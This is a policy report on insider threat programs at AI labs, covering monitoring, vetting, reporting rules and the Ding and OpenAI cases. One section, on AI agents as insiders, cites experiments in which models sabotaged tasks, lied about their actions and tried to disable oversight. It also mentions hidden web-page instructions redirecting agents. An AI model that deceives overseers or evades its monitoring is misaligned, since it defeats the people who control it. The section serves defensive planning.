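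The withdrawal did not settle whether the department had the legal authority in the first place. Neither did November's removal of the classification for weights, since the June order did not depend on that classification. Khawam and Schnabel, citing The Information, add that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

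A lab should prepare for another such letter by working out which accounts it would suspend and who could take over urgent work. If the example lab received one about its newest model, 60 of the 150 people who run its most sensitive systems might have to stop using that model the same evening. The lab should also check whether the letter covers permanent residents, because suspending them unnecessarily could break section 1324b. Anthropic described its order as covering "foreign nationals", a phrase that could include permanent residents, while Mayer Brown used the legal term "foreign persons", which does not. The lab should keep paying people who lose access and tell them that they are not under suspicion.

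### Whether nationality should decide

Some members of Congress want to exclude Chinese citizens from sensitive AI work. In January 2026, 11 senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban them from the department's 17 national laboratories. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026) reports that about 3,200 Chinese citizens received clearance to work there in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents.

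The senators argue that only a ban would work, for two reasons. First, Chinese law requires every citizen to support the country's intelligence work, and the state intimidates people overseas, so even a loyal and honest researcher might have to cooperate. Second, the department cannot reliably vet thousands of people whose ties to the Communist Party may be hidden.

The first step is the stronger one. Vetting looks for signs of bad intentions or secret obligations, and someone who comes under pressure next year, when police visit their parents, has neither today. There has also been a serious case at Google. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former engineer there, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

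But a citizenship ban would be a poor match for the danger the senators describe. The police can visit the parents of a naturalized American just as easily, and a ban would miss anyone of another nationality who sells secrets for money. The duty to help Chinese intelligence also matters much less if no one person can copy the weights. And while the government can set entry rules for its own sites, including the national laboratories, a private company that copied the ban without a legal requirement would probably face discrimination claims.

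Khawam and Schnabel's graduated scheme would instead judge people by their contacts and conduct. This would suit the Ding case, since prosecutors showed that he had secretly worked with Chinese technology companies while employed at Google. An employer can ask everyone about outside work and investigate false answers. The approach is weakest against a patient recruit who has no suspicious contacts, or whose records are in a country that won't share them. A ban on employing Chinese citizens would stop such a recruit only if they held Chinese citizenship.

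Others warn that suspicion itself helps rival states. In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, Donovan (2026), a former White House official for research security, recalls the case of Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States detained and deported Qian in the 1950s because it suspected him of communist sympathies, and he went on to build China's missile and space programs. Donovan observes that when an agency refuses to fund a researcher on security grounds, the researcher keeps the idea and has a new reason to take it elsewhere. The same is true of an AI researcher who leaves a company knowing its training methods.

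One famous case can't show how often this happens. Donovan also mentions surveys in which up to 75 percent of scientists were looking for jobs abroad, but they were reacting to research cuts as well as security rules. The best evidence on the effects of suspicion comes from an earlier government program.

### What the China Initiative did to scientists

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute people who committed economic espionage or stole trade secrets for China. Many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese jobs or grants, with no allegation of spying. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted, though many of the others were abroad or still awaiting trial. The department ended the initiative in February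 2022.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022, when the initiative was ending. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages could be too high for the whole group. The researchers also traced the addresses on published papers and found that the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States to China rose steadily. China was spending heavily on research in those years, which could account for some of the rise.

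Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of U.S.–China Tensions on U.S. Science*, used a stronger design to study related investigations into grant holders' foreign ties, which the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. They followed more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, particularly after accounting for the impact of their papers. The comparison rules out causes that affected all international work equally, but other strains on relations with China could also have contributed.

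Fear has not yet led Chinese researchers to leave US institutions in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019 were still at one. High pay and access to large computing clusters probably help keep them there.

For an AI company, losing useful work may therefore be a more immediate danger than resignations. The scientists in these studies avoided grants and collaborations that might attract attention. Lab staff might similarly stop volunteering for sensitive projects. They might also withhold reports that an insider threat program depends on, such as an approach by a foreign official, because they expect the reports to count against them.

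### One hiring decision

Suppose the example lab wants to hire a Chinese citizen who works for a competitor on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled workers. The job is on the team that runs large training jobs, and it includes permission to move weights. The lab could proceed like this:

1. **Advertise the job without a citizenship requirement.** No law or contract requires one. The advertisement can mention that some duties may need an export license.
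2. **Choose the candidate on merit.** The interviewers ask every applicant whether they have the right to work in the United States and whether they need a visa sponsor. They do not ask where anyone was born.
3. **Collect export information after the offer.** An export officer gives the same form to everyone hired for the team and keeps it away from the hiring manager. Human resources checks the right to work separately, and lets the new employee choose which of the legally acceptable documents to show.
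4. **Decide whether the job needs a license.** The lab must do this before it files the visa petition, because, as Mondaq explains, employers have to disclose there whether the worker needs one. The weights do not currently require a license. The team also has access to designs for a custom chip, which might.
5. **Apply for a license or change the job.** If the candidate could do the work without seeing the chip designs, the lab should simply restrict those files. Otherwise, it applies to BIS and keeps the designs from the candidate until it gets an answer.
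6. **Vet the candidate like anyone else at that level.** The checks on finances, outside work and contacts are the same ones an American would face. The lab asks whether the candidate still has a post at a Chinese university. A past job at an organization on the government's Entity List of restricted organizations would not prevent the hire, but BIS treats a release to someone on leave from such an organization as a release to the organization itself.
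7. **Set the limits and explain them.** The candidate can move weights with a colleague's approval, like everyone else on the team, but does not run weapons tests. The lab reviews these limits if the candidate's immigration status changes or the government issues a new order.

The answers would be different for an equally qualified person with another status, even if both were born in the same city in China:

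| Candidate born in China | Protected from citizenship-status discrimination? | EAR: export to | ITAR: export to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | No export | No export |
| Permanent resident | Usually | No export | No export |
| Person granted asylum | Yes | No export | No export |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, formerly Chinese | No | Canada | Canada and China |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | No | China | China, with a policy of denial |

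Title VII protects all five from discrimination based on national origin. The first three could run the weapons tests without an export license, but some of them may have closer ties to China than the last two, so export status is a poor guide to whom the lab can trust.

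## Monitoring activity on research systems

A company can learn a lot about people from background checks and export forms, but not what they will later do with its files. Federal agencies address this with user activity monitoring, the recording and analysis of what identified people do on an organization's computers. An AI company can buy the same kind of software, but the results will be harder to interpret because normal research often looks like theft.

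### What federal monitoring requires

The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for the government's most sensitive computers, defines the practice in a directive called CNSSD 504. An agency must be able to see and log what a particular person is doing at any moment, on every device that reaches government information. The National Insider Threat Task Force expects monitoring software to do at least five things on every classified computer, including those with no network connection:

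- record keystrokes
- capture the full content of applications, such as email, chat and data going in or out
- capture what is on the screen
- keep copies of files the user handles
- raise an alert when activity meets conditions the program has set.

Ordinary audit logs record events such as logins, downloads, print jobs and permission changes. The task force does not accept them as a substitute, because they leave out keystrokes, screens and the contents of files.

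The method depends on tying every action to a named person, so a lab that adopted it would have to give up shared administrator accounts. Suppose a researcher at the example lab copies 400 gigabytes from a training cluster at two in the morning. The alert might go through these steps:

1. Software on the cluster records the copy under the researcher's own account.
2. The record meets a trigger, which is a set of logical conditions. This one looks for transfers of more than 100 gigabytes by someone not assigned to the project.
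3. An analyst receives the alert, ideally within minutes, and looks at what the researcher did before and after the copy.
4. The analyst checks other records. The researcher joined the project on Monday and nobody had updated the list, so the analyst closes the alert.
5. If nothing had explained the copy, the program would have opened a preliminary inquiry.

Some suspicious behavior is hard to describe in a fixed rule. To detect it, insider threat programs use a baseline, a statistical picture of normal activity, and look for departures from it. The software can compare people with their own past activity or with colleagues in similar jobs. The task force describes combining large amounts of data as a first step toward a baseline. Analysts then have to work out what each departure means, and the task force considers installing the software only part of monitoring.

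A lab should copy the named accounts and the triggers, but use the other measures sparingly. Recordings of researchers' screens and keystrokes would contain passwords, private messages and many of the training methods the lab wants to protect, so a thief could get most of what he wanted from the recordings alone. The lab could make full recordings routinely only on systems that hold model weights, and elsewhere only for a specific inquiry that a lawyer has approved.

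The task force also advises agencies to hide the details of their triggers from IT staff, who install the software and hold the most powerful accounts. This is harder in a lab, where infrastructure engineers have to help connect the monitoring software to unusual systems. The engineer on the insider threat team could set the trigger thresholds and keep them private, while the lab tells everyone what kinds of activity it records.

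### Why research work is hard to baseline

Baselines suit repetitive jobs, but research has few steady patterns. A payroll clerk opens mostly the same files every month, so a sudden download of engineering documents stands out.

Ordinary research work can look like theft. A training run regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that it can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, and engineers routinely move them between clusters. A researcher who has just changed teams may read hundreds of unfamiliar documents in a week, as might someone collecting secrets for a competitor. Broad access to code makes the two even harder to tell apart.

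New tools can also change everybody's behavior at once. Monitoring software may need weeks to learn the new pattern, and by then the lab may have adopted another tool. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks, make this worse. If an engineer asks an agent to trace a bug and the agent uses the engineer's account, the logs may show the engineer opening 5,000 files in ten minutes.

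A baseline learned from an employee's past activity can also miss a slow theft. If the employee has copied a few confidential documents every week since being hired, the software will treat the copying as normal. Comparing the employee with colleagues would help in a large department, but less in a team of six people who all do different jobs.

The example lab should therefore rely mostly on fixed rules about events that should almost never happen. It could raise an alert whenever weights leave an approved system, someone disables a safeguard without a recorded reason, an account turns off its own logging, or research files go to a personal cloud account. None of these rules requires a baseline of normal work. Neither the rules nor a baseline would catch a researcher who memorizes a result.

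### How many alerts would be right

Even a good alert produces mostly false alarms when few insiders are thieves. Suppose three of the example lab's 3,000 staff are stealing from it, and an alert catches 90 percent of thieves but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it would flag 2.7 thieves and about 30 innocent people, so only about 8 percent of its alerts would be correct.

| Who the alert covers | Real insiders among them | Innocent people it flags | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
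|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff | 3 | 1% | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| All 3,000 staff | 3 | 5% | 2.7 | 150 | Under 2% |
| The 150 with top access | 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 1.5 | 38% |
| The 150 with top access | 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 7.5 | 11% |

Monitoring only the 150 makes each alert far more credible, but the lab would miss the other two insiders, who might be the ones selling training methods.

All these figures rest on assumptions that favor the software. Nobody knows how many insiders a lab has, and in a year with none, every alert would be false. There are also too few known cases to measure a 90 percent detection rate. The false alerts may also recur. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of staff every month, the lab gets about 360 false alerts a year. At ten hours each, they would take 3,600 hours, nearly all the time of its two insider threat analysts.

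An alert that is right 8 percent of the time is still useful, because choosing people at random would find an insider only 0.1 percent of the time. Such an alert justifies discreetly reviewing the flagged person's project assignments, but not suspending them or telling their manager that they are a suspect.

A second signal with the same error rates could help a great deal if it were independent of the first. About 2.4 insiders and 0.3 innocent people would set off both, so nearly 90 percent of the double alerts would point to actual insiders. But signals in a research company are seldom independent. A researcher who changes projects will copy more data, read unfamiliar files and perhaps work unusual hours, all for the same innocent reason.

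The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, did a similar calculation for polygraph tests in its 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It assumed a fairly accurate test and 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, the same rate as in the example lab. If the threshold were set to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If the threshold were set so that only 39 innocent people failed, eight of the spies would pass.

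The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using them to screen staff. The trade-off also applies to monitoring software, because anyone who sets a threshold has to choose between more false accusations and more missed spies. Buyers therefore need to know a product's false-positive rate as well as its detection rate.

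### What Google recorded about Linwei Ding

The theft by former Google engineer Linwei Ding is a useful test of monitoring because Google was already doing a lot of it. Most of the details come from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), so some are allegations that the jury did not have to decide.

Google logged file transfers and ran a data loss prevention system, which detects certain data leaving a network. It also compared employees' login locations with their office badge use, and automatically limited network access for staff traveling to China.

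Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. His job gave him legitimate access to the files, and he changed their format before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During that year he also spent five months in China, where he helped raise money for a startup that had offered to make him its chief technology officer. He never told Google about the startup.

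In December 2023, Google caught him uploading more files to a second personal account. On December 8, he told an investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on December 26. Three days later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of another startup. Google then cut off his access, searched his past activity and found records of the earlier uploads, the oldest dating back 19 months.

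Google might reasonably have missed the first uploads among the transfers of a very large workforce, but its delay after December 8 is harder to defend. By then it had confirmed that Ding had made an unauthorized upload, so false positives were no longer much of a concern, and searching his past transfers would have been proportionate. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which must have been after the interview. After any confirmed upload of this kind, a lab should automatically search the person's transfer history and restrict their access until someone has read the results.

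The case is weaker evidence of foreign espionage than it appeared after the jury's verdict in January 2026. In August, the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. The trade secret convictions stood. Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

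Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A lab should assume that an employee trained by an intelligence service would do better.

### Limiting what one person can do

A company can also use controls that make theft difficult whether or not anyone notices the attempt. These controls don't require anyone to judge who is suspicious, so they produce no false accusations, but they do slow people down. Three main controls of this type protect model weights.

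The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the model weights. Most researchers need to run, test or further train a model, and they can do all of that through a controlled service that doesn't let them copy the weights. In a 2024 study on securing model weights, RAND recommended keeping all copies on a few controlled systems and reducing the number of people with access.

Two-person approval prevents anyone from exporting weights or disabling a safeguard alone. If each of the 150 people at the example lab made two such requests a week, and each approval took five minutes, colleagues would spend 25 hours a week on approvals. The lab can spare that time, but people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. They may also do favors for colleagues. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days at Ding's request. An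 approver should therefore come from another team, see exactly what the request would do, and know that refusing is acceptable.

A cap on outbound data slows theft because model weights are so large. If the lab allowed only ten gigabytes a day to leave the systems that hold the weights, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days instead of a few hours. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size would still leave a thief needing 50 days, which gives analysts time to notice. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was using early versions of such caps. Caps are harder to apply to systems that serve customers, because a popular model legitimately sends out a lot of data. They also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the lab needs physical controls too.

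None of this protects training methods very well. The pages that Ding took would probably fit into less than a gigabyte, and he needed them for his job. A lab could require two people to approve every document a researcher opens, but that would stall its research. To protect methods, a lab has to combine moderate limits on who can read which files with monitoring of where those files go.

The right mix of controls changes as a project develops. Most ideas that researchers try on small models will fail, so at that stage the lab should leave access fairly open and only keep logs. Once an idea works well enough that a competitor would pay for it, the lab should move the code and results into a restricted repository. The lab should have the cap and two-person approval in place before a large training run saves its first valuable checkpoint, since engineers will resist adding them halfway through.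 On-call engineers also need a way to act alone in an emergency, with an immediate notice to a second person who reviews the action the same day.

Closer monitoring of individuals makes the most sense when there is a specific reason for it, such as a resignation. Because people who leave often take files with them, the lab could review a departing employee's file transfers over the previous few months. It should do this for everyone who resigns from a sensitive team, so that managers don't choose whom to suspect.

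To protect model weights and safeguards, a fast-moving company should spend first on limiting access, because behavioral analytics are of little use to a lab that doesn't yet know who can copy its best model.

### What the law allows

US law lets private employers monitor their own systems fairly freely, provided they tell people. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally forbids intercepting messages, but allows it if one party to the communication consents. Employers usually get this consent through a signed policy and a notice on the login screen, much as government agencies do. New York also requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and have them acknowledge it.

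An employer can record that someone sent files from a work laptop to a personal cloud account, but an investigator who finds a saved password should not use it to open the account. In the Ding case, the FBI obtained a search warrant for the contents of his accounts.

California adds several limits. Its constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the government, so a court may ask whether monitoring went further than it needed to. Recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it, which matters if monitoring software captures sound during a video call. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, employees of larger companies have a right to know what data the company collects about them and, with exceptions, to see it. Since January 2026, regulations under that act have required a risk assessment for automated systems that infer things such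 as an employee's reliability or behavior from systematic observation. A system that gives researchers risk scores would probably need one.

The National Labor Relations Act protects most employees who discuss pay or working conditions with one another, whether or not they have a union. A lab that set a trigger for words like "union" or "open letter" would risk a lawsuit and damage the morale that staff reporting depends on.

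Offices in Europe need their own monitoring rules. Under European data protection law, monitoring must be necessary and proportionate, and an employee's signed consent is seldom enough, because employees can't freely refuse their employer. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read his private messages without first telling him how far its monitoring went. In Germany, an elected works council normally has to agree before a company introduces software that can monitor staff. The example lab could avoid most of these problems by keeping its weights, and the heaviest monitoring, out of its European offices.

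A company can generally search its own systems for its own reasons. But if a government agency asks it to search a particular employee's files, a court may treat the company as acting for the government, and the constitutional limits on government searches would then apply. The lab's lawyers should handle any such request, even an informal one.

### AI agents with company credentials

Some users on a lab's systems are now AI agents, which can read code, start training jobs and move files using either their own credentials or an engineer's. These agents have the trusted access that makes an insider dangerous, but most government frameworks define an insider as a person.

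Two recent papers propose widening the definition of an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as a person whose potentially harmful behavior betrays the trust placed in them, and suggests replacing "person" with "entity". It proposes comparing human and AI insiders on the same features, including how much access they have, how well they conceal their actions, whether someone outside is directing them, and when they become harmful. Outside direction carries over especially well to AI. A foreign intelligence service might recruit an employee with money, while an attacker might redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

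Other parts of the comparison are less convincing. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that "benign intentions" is less clear-cut for an AI system than for a person. They also admit that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them even for humans, which is a reason to test them before applying them to software.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) examines models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It focuses mainly on government, where models now run on classified military networks and the Pentagon's AI platform has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions and tried to disable oversight. The researchers accept that these experiments do not show how a model will behave in normal use, but they argue that agencies should prepare anyway. They recommend testing each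 model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously with the ability to block its actions, and adding controls that still hold if testing and monitoring fail.

The risks from AI models and from people differ in ways that affect how a lab should respond, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable." A lab can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does and withdraw its credentials in a second, none of which it could do to an employee. But thousands of agents may be copies of one model and share the same flaw, whereas three dishonest employees in 3,000 are probably dishonest for separate reasons.

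False positives also cause fewer problems when the lab monitors agents rather than people. Suppose the example lab's staff each start ten agent sessions a day, 30,000 in total, and a monitor wrongly flags one session in a thousand. The lab would get 30 false alerts a day, far more than its analysts could investigate if each one put a person's reputation at risk. But the lab can pause a flagged session, without accusing anyone, until the engineer who started it has looked at the alert, which takes a few minutes.

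Official insider threat guidance does not yet address the risk from AI agents themselves. CISA revised its guide in September 2026, but the new material on AI covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out this gap, though several of the experts it quotes work for companies that sell security products and so have an interest in drawing attention to it. In April, the NSA (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency and others jointly published separate advice, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which a lab should read alongside the insider threat guides.

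The example lab can act before there is a new definition. It should give every agent its own account, so that an engineer's record shows only what the engineer did. It should also name a person responsible for each agent. An agent's credentials should cover a single task and then expire. Agents should not be able to export weights or change their own monitoring. Where the lab requires two people to approve a request, an agent should never count as one of them, since an engineer who controls the agent could otherwise approve the request alone.

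## Reporting concerns and responding to them

Monitoring software can't show that a stranger has offered an engineer money or that police have visited her parents, so a company usually learns such things only if somebody tells it. The government requires people with clearances to report a long list of events in their private lives, and an AI company should copy only a small part of that list.

### What clearance holders and contractors report

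Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) sets reporting rules for people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive government position (Security Executive Agent, 2017). People with higher levels of access have more reporting duties.

Everyone covered by the directive must submit an itinerary before a private trip abroad and normally wait for approval, which the agency can refuse. They must report any private contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing ties of affection or obligation with foreign nationals, and any contact in which they exchange personal information with a foreign national. Casual public contact is exempt, and after the first report they need to report only significant changes.

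People with Secret access also report bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, arrests, foreign passports and treatment for alcohol or drug problems. People with Top Secret access report all of this, plus foreign bank accounts and property, windfalls of $10,000 or more, marriages, live-in partners, and foreign roommates who stay longer than 30 days.

The directive also requires clearance holders to report each other for heavy drinking, drug use, crime, unexplained wealth, excessive debt, refusal to follow security rules, and mental health problems that might affect someone's ability to protect secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*, treats these reports as part of the continuous evaluation of everyone with a clearance. People who fail to report can lose their clearance.

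The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) expects cleared contractors to report anything that could affect an employee's eligibility or that points to a potential threat. Under the NISPOM, contractors must also report suspicious contacts, such as an attempt by a person of any nationality to get unauthorized access to classified information, but they must not report rumor or innuendo. If a contractor learns of actual, probable or possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at one of its sites, it must promptly write to the nearest FBI field office and send DCSA a copy.

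Even the government found the travel rule hard to apply to industry. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* acknowledges the burden of collecting individual trip reports from more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities. The Defense Department gave its contractors until August 2022 to start reporting, 18 months after the rule took effect.

### Why the list fails in an AI company

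SEAD 3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or national, including green card holders. At the example lab, a friendship between two engineers at neighboring desks could be reportable. A researcher who grew up in Seoul would have to list her parents, her school friends and probably most of her co-authors.

If each of the lab's 3,000 staff had ten such relationships and took two private trips abroad a year, the lab would receive 30,000 contact reports at the start and 6,000 itineraries every year. At ten minutes each, the contact reports alone would take 5,000 hours, more than the lab's two insider threat analysts work in a year.

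Limiting the duty to report foreign contacts to the 150 people who can move weights or switch off safeguards would solve the workload problem, since their 1,500 reports would take about 250 hours. But it wouldn't make the reports much more useful. If almost everyone has a page of foreign contacts, having one doesn't help an analyst find the one person in trouble. The resulting list of engineers' relatives abroad would also be worth stealing.

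The burden would also fall more heavily on employees with family abroad. An employee from India would need permission to attend a wedding there, while a colleague whose whole family lives in Ohio would have little to report. Scientists who fear that their background counts against them already avoid sensitive work, and this rule would confirm that fear. If a private company also requires employees to report on colleagues, a manager who collects reports of somebody's depression or drinking may be gathering information that disability law restricts.

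### A narrower rule

One item in SEAD 3 is a better starting point, and the lab could build its whole rule around it. The item requires reports of "attempted elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement" to obtain protected information, whatever the method. It depends on what another person did, so it applies in the same way to an employee from Ohio and one from India.

| Subject | SEAD 3 | The example lab |
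|---|---|---|
| Private travel | Itinerary and usually approval | No report, unless the traveler takes a company device |
| Friends, relatives and co-authors abroad | Report close or continuing ties | No report of ordinary contact |
| Approaches and requests for information | Report attempts to get protected information | Copy for all staff, and include unpublished research |
| Money | Report serious debts and, with Top Secret access, windfalls | Report payments, gifts or jobs from a foreign government, a competitor or anyone who wants company information |
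| Pressure on relatives | Report coercion, with no separate mention of relatives | Report any threat or official visit that seems connected to the employee's work |
| Colleagues | Report drinking, debts, mental health and more | Report specific acts, such as copying weights or borrowing a badge |
| Journalists | Report contacts that seek classified information | No report |

The 600 people in the upper two vetting tiers don't need to report every change, because the questionnaire already covers close foreign ties.

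Two earlier cases suggest that undisclosed payments and jobs belong in the rule. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes two Twitter employees who gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. One of them, Abouammo, was a US citizen, and prosecutors said he gave the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. A rule about foreign relatives or citizenship would have been a poor way to find him, but he would have broken a rule against undisclosed payments and jobs, as would Linwei Ding, who hid his work for Chinese companies from Google.

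Neither man would have reported himself. The rule mainly helps honest staff recognize trouble early, and it gives the lab a clear violation to act on when someone lies. The lab could ask everyone to confirm once a year that they have nothing to report, so that a false answer is on record.

AI researchers get job offers constantly, so the lab should exempt ordinary ones from reporting, including those from foreign companies. Staff should still report a recruiter who asks for unpublished details, offers a fee to discuss their current project or speaks for a foreign government. Recruitment by an intelligence service often begins as something harmless, like a paid consultation, so staff will need examples. The government's *SEAD 3 Toolkit* has posters about foreign agents who pose as legitimate contacts or colleagues, and the lab could easily adapt them.

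Under SEAD 3, an unreported trip or friendship can itself be a clue, and a lab with the narrower rule would lose that clue. This loss seems acceptable because so many of the reports would describe ordinary family contact.

### Getting help without losing a job

An employee under pressure has good reasons to keep quiet. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If they confess and are fired, they could therefore have to return to the country the threats are coming from.

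The lab should promise in writing that no one will lose pay, rank or visa sponsorship for promptly reporting an approach or a threat. Employees should first speak to a named person outside their chain of command. Before hearing any details, that person should explain what they will have to pass on and to whom. The lab should also pay for an independent lawyer for the employee, because its own lawyers represent the company.

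The lab may then need to restrict the employee's access. If a weight custodian's brother has been detained, the lab could remove the custodian's permission to copy weights and give the custodian other, equally good work for a few months. This also protects the employee a little, because they can truthfully say they no longer have access. If the employee agrees, the lab can bring in the FBI, which investigates threats by foreign governments against people in the United States. The bureau can do much less for a brother in another country, and the lab should tell the employee so.

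The lab can tell someone who has already handed over files that coming forward will count in their favor, but it can't offer them immunity from prosecution or guarantee them a job.

### The OpenAI recording-device case

According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found a recording device on September 30, 2026, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper. OpenAI confirmed that it had found a hidden device, told the FBI and fired an employee. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025.

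The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced one charge against Alfozan, for using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

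Many of the public details are allegations. Prosecutors say that Alfozan planted the device around September 28 and was not authorized to use the room. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports a claim that he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build an encrypted recorder. Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him by WhatsApp for an AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They say he had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and that a Saudi military official booked the flight his wife and son left on after his arrest. His lawyers reply that the official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem.

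The espionage theory has not done well in court so far. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on October 19 but approved his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post. The defense says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors responded that nobody should presume their investigation is complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They have since asked to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was due on December 3.

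Alfozan's lawyer told the court that he holds a green card and was weeks from citizenship, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026). If so, he was not a foreign person under export law, and a lab's extra checks based on export status would have missed him.

### Handling a case from report to closure

Suppose an employee of the example lab finds a similar device behind a television.

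An employee who finds a suspicious device should leave it where it is and call the insider threat team, which opens a file with the time, the place and the name of the one person in charge of the case. It helps that the report concerns an object and not a person, because the team can start without favoring a suspect. The team moves sensitive meetings elsewhere without announcing why.

Next, the lab checks who entered the room and who had a reason to. OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and trace it to an employee. According to the complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, and he had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. Either could be innocent, since people look for free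 rooms. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. That is much stronger evidence, because few people have a reason to look there, and it has nothing to do with his nationality. A lab that does the same should use a camera without a microphone, since California restricts the recording of private conversations.

The team should meet the same day with a lawyer and someone from human resources. It should exclude the suspect's manager and, because the device was in an executive room, any executive who might be involved.

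The people at the meeting have to choose support, restriction, inquiry or some combination. An employee who reports that someone has threatened her parents needs support. A single upload of work files to a personal account calls for restricted access and a search of past transfers. A concealed recorder calls for an inquiry, but the timing is difficult. Suspending the suspect immediately protects the lab's secrets but also alerts the suspect. Waiting may produce better evidence, as it allegedly did at OpenAI. According to the complaint, Alfozan later left behind a bag containing his identification and a second recording device. The lab should wait only if it can limit the damage in the meantime, for instance by finding a routine reason to withdraw the suspect's access to model weights.

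The team has to preserve evidence from the first hour. It photographs the device, notes everyone who handles it and doesn't try to break its encryption. It also copies badge records and logs before the systems automatically delete them. The file should keep observations, such as "entered the room at 6:40 p.m.", separate from guesses, such as "may be working for a foreign government".

An AI company may be able to read the conversations of a suspect or a suspect's relative who uses its chatbot, a temptation most employers don't face. The company should forbid its insider threat team from opening these personal accounts and leave them to investigators with a warrant. Otherwise, customers would have reason to wonder whether it reads other people's chats too.

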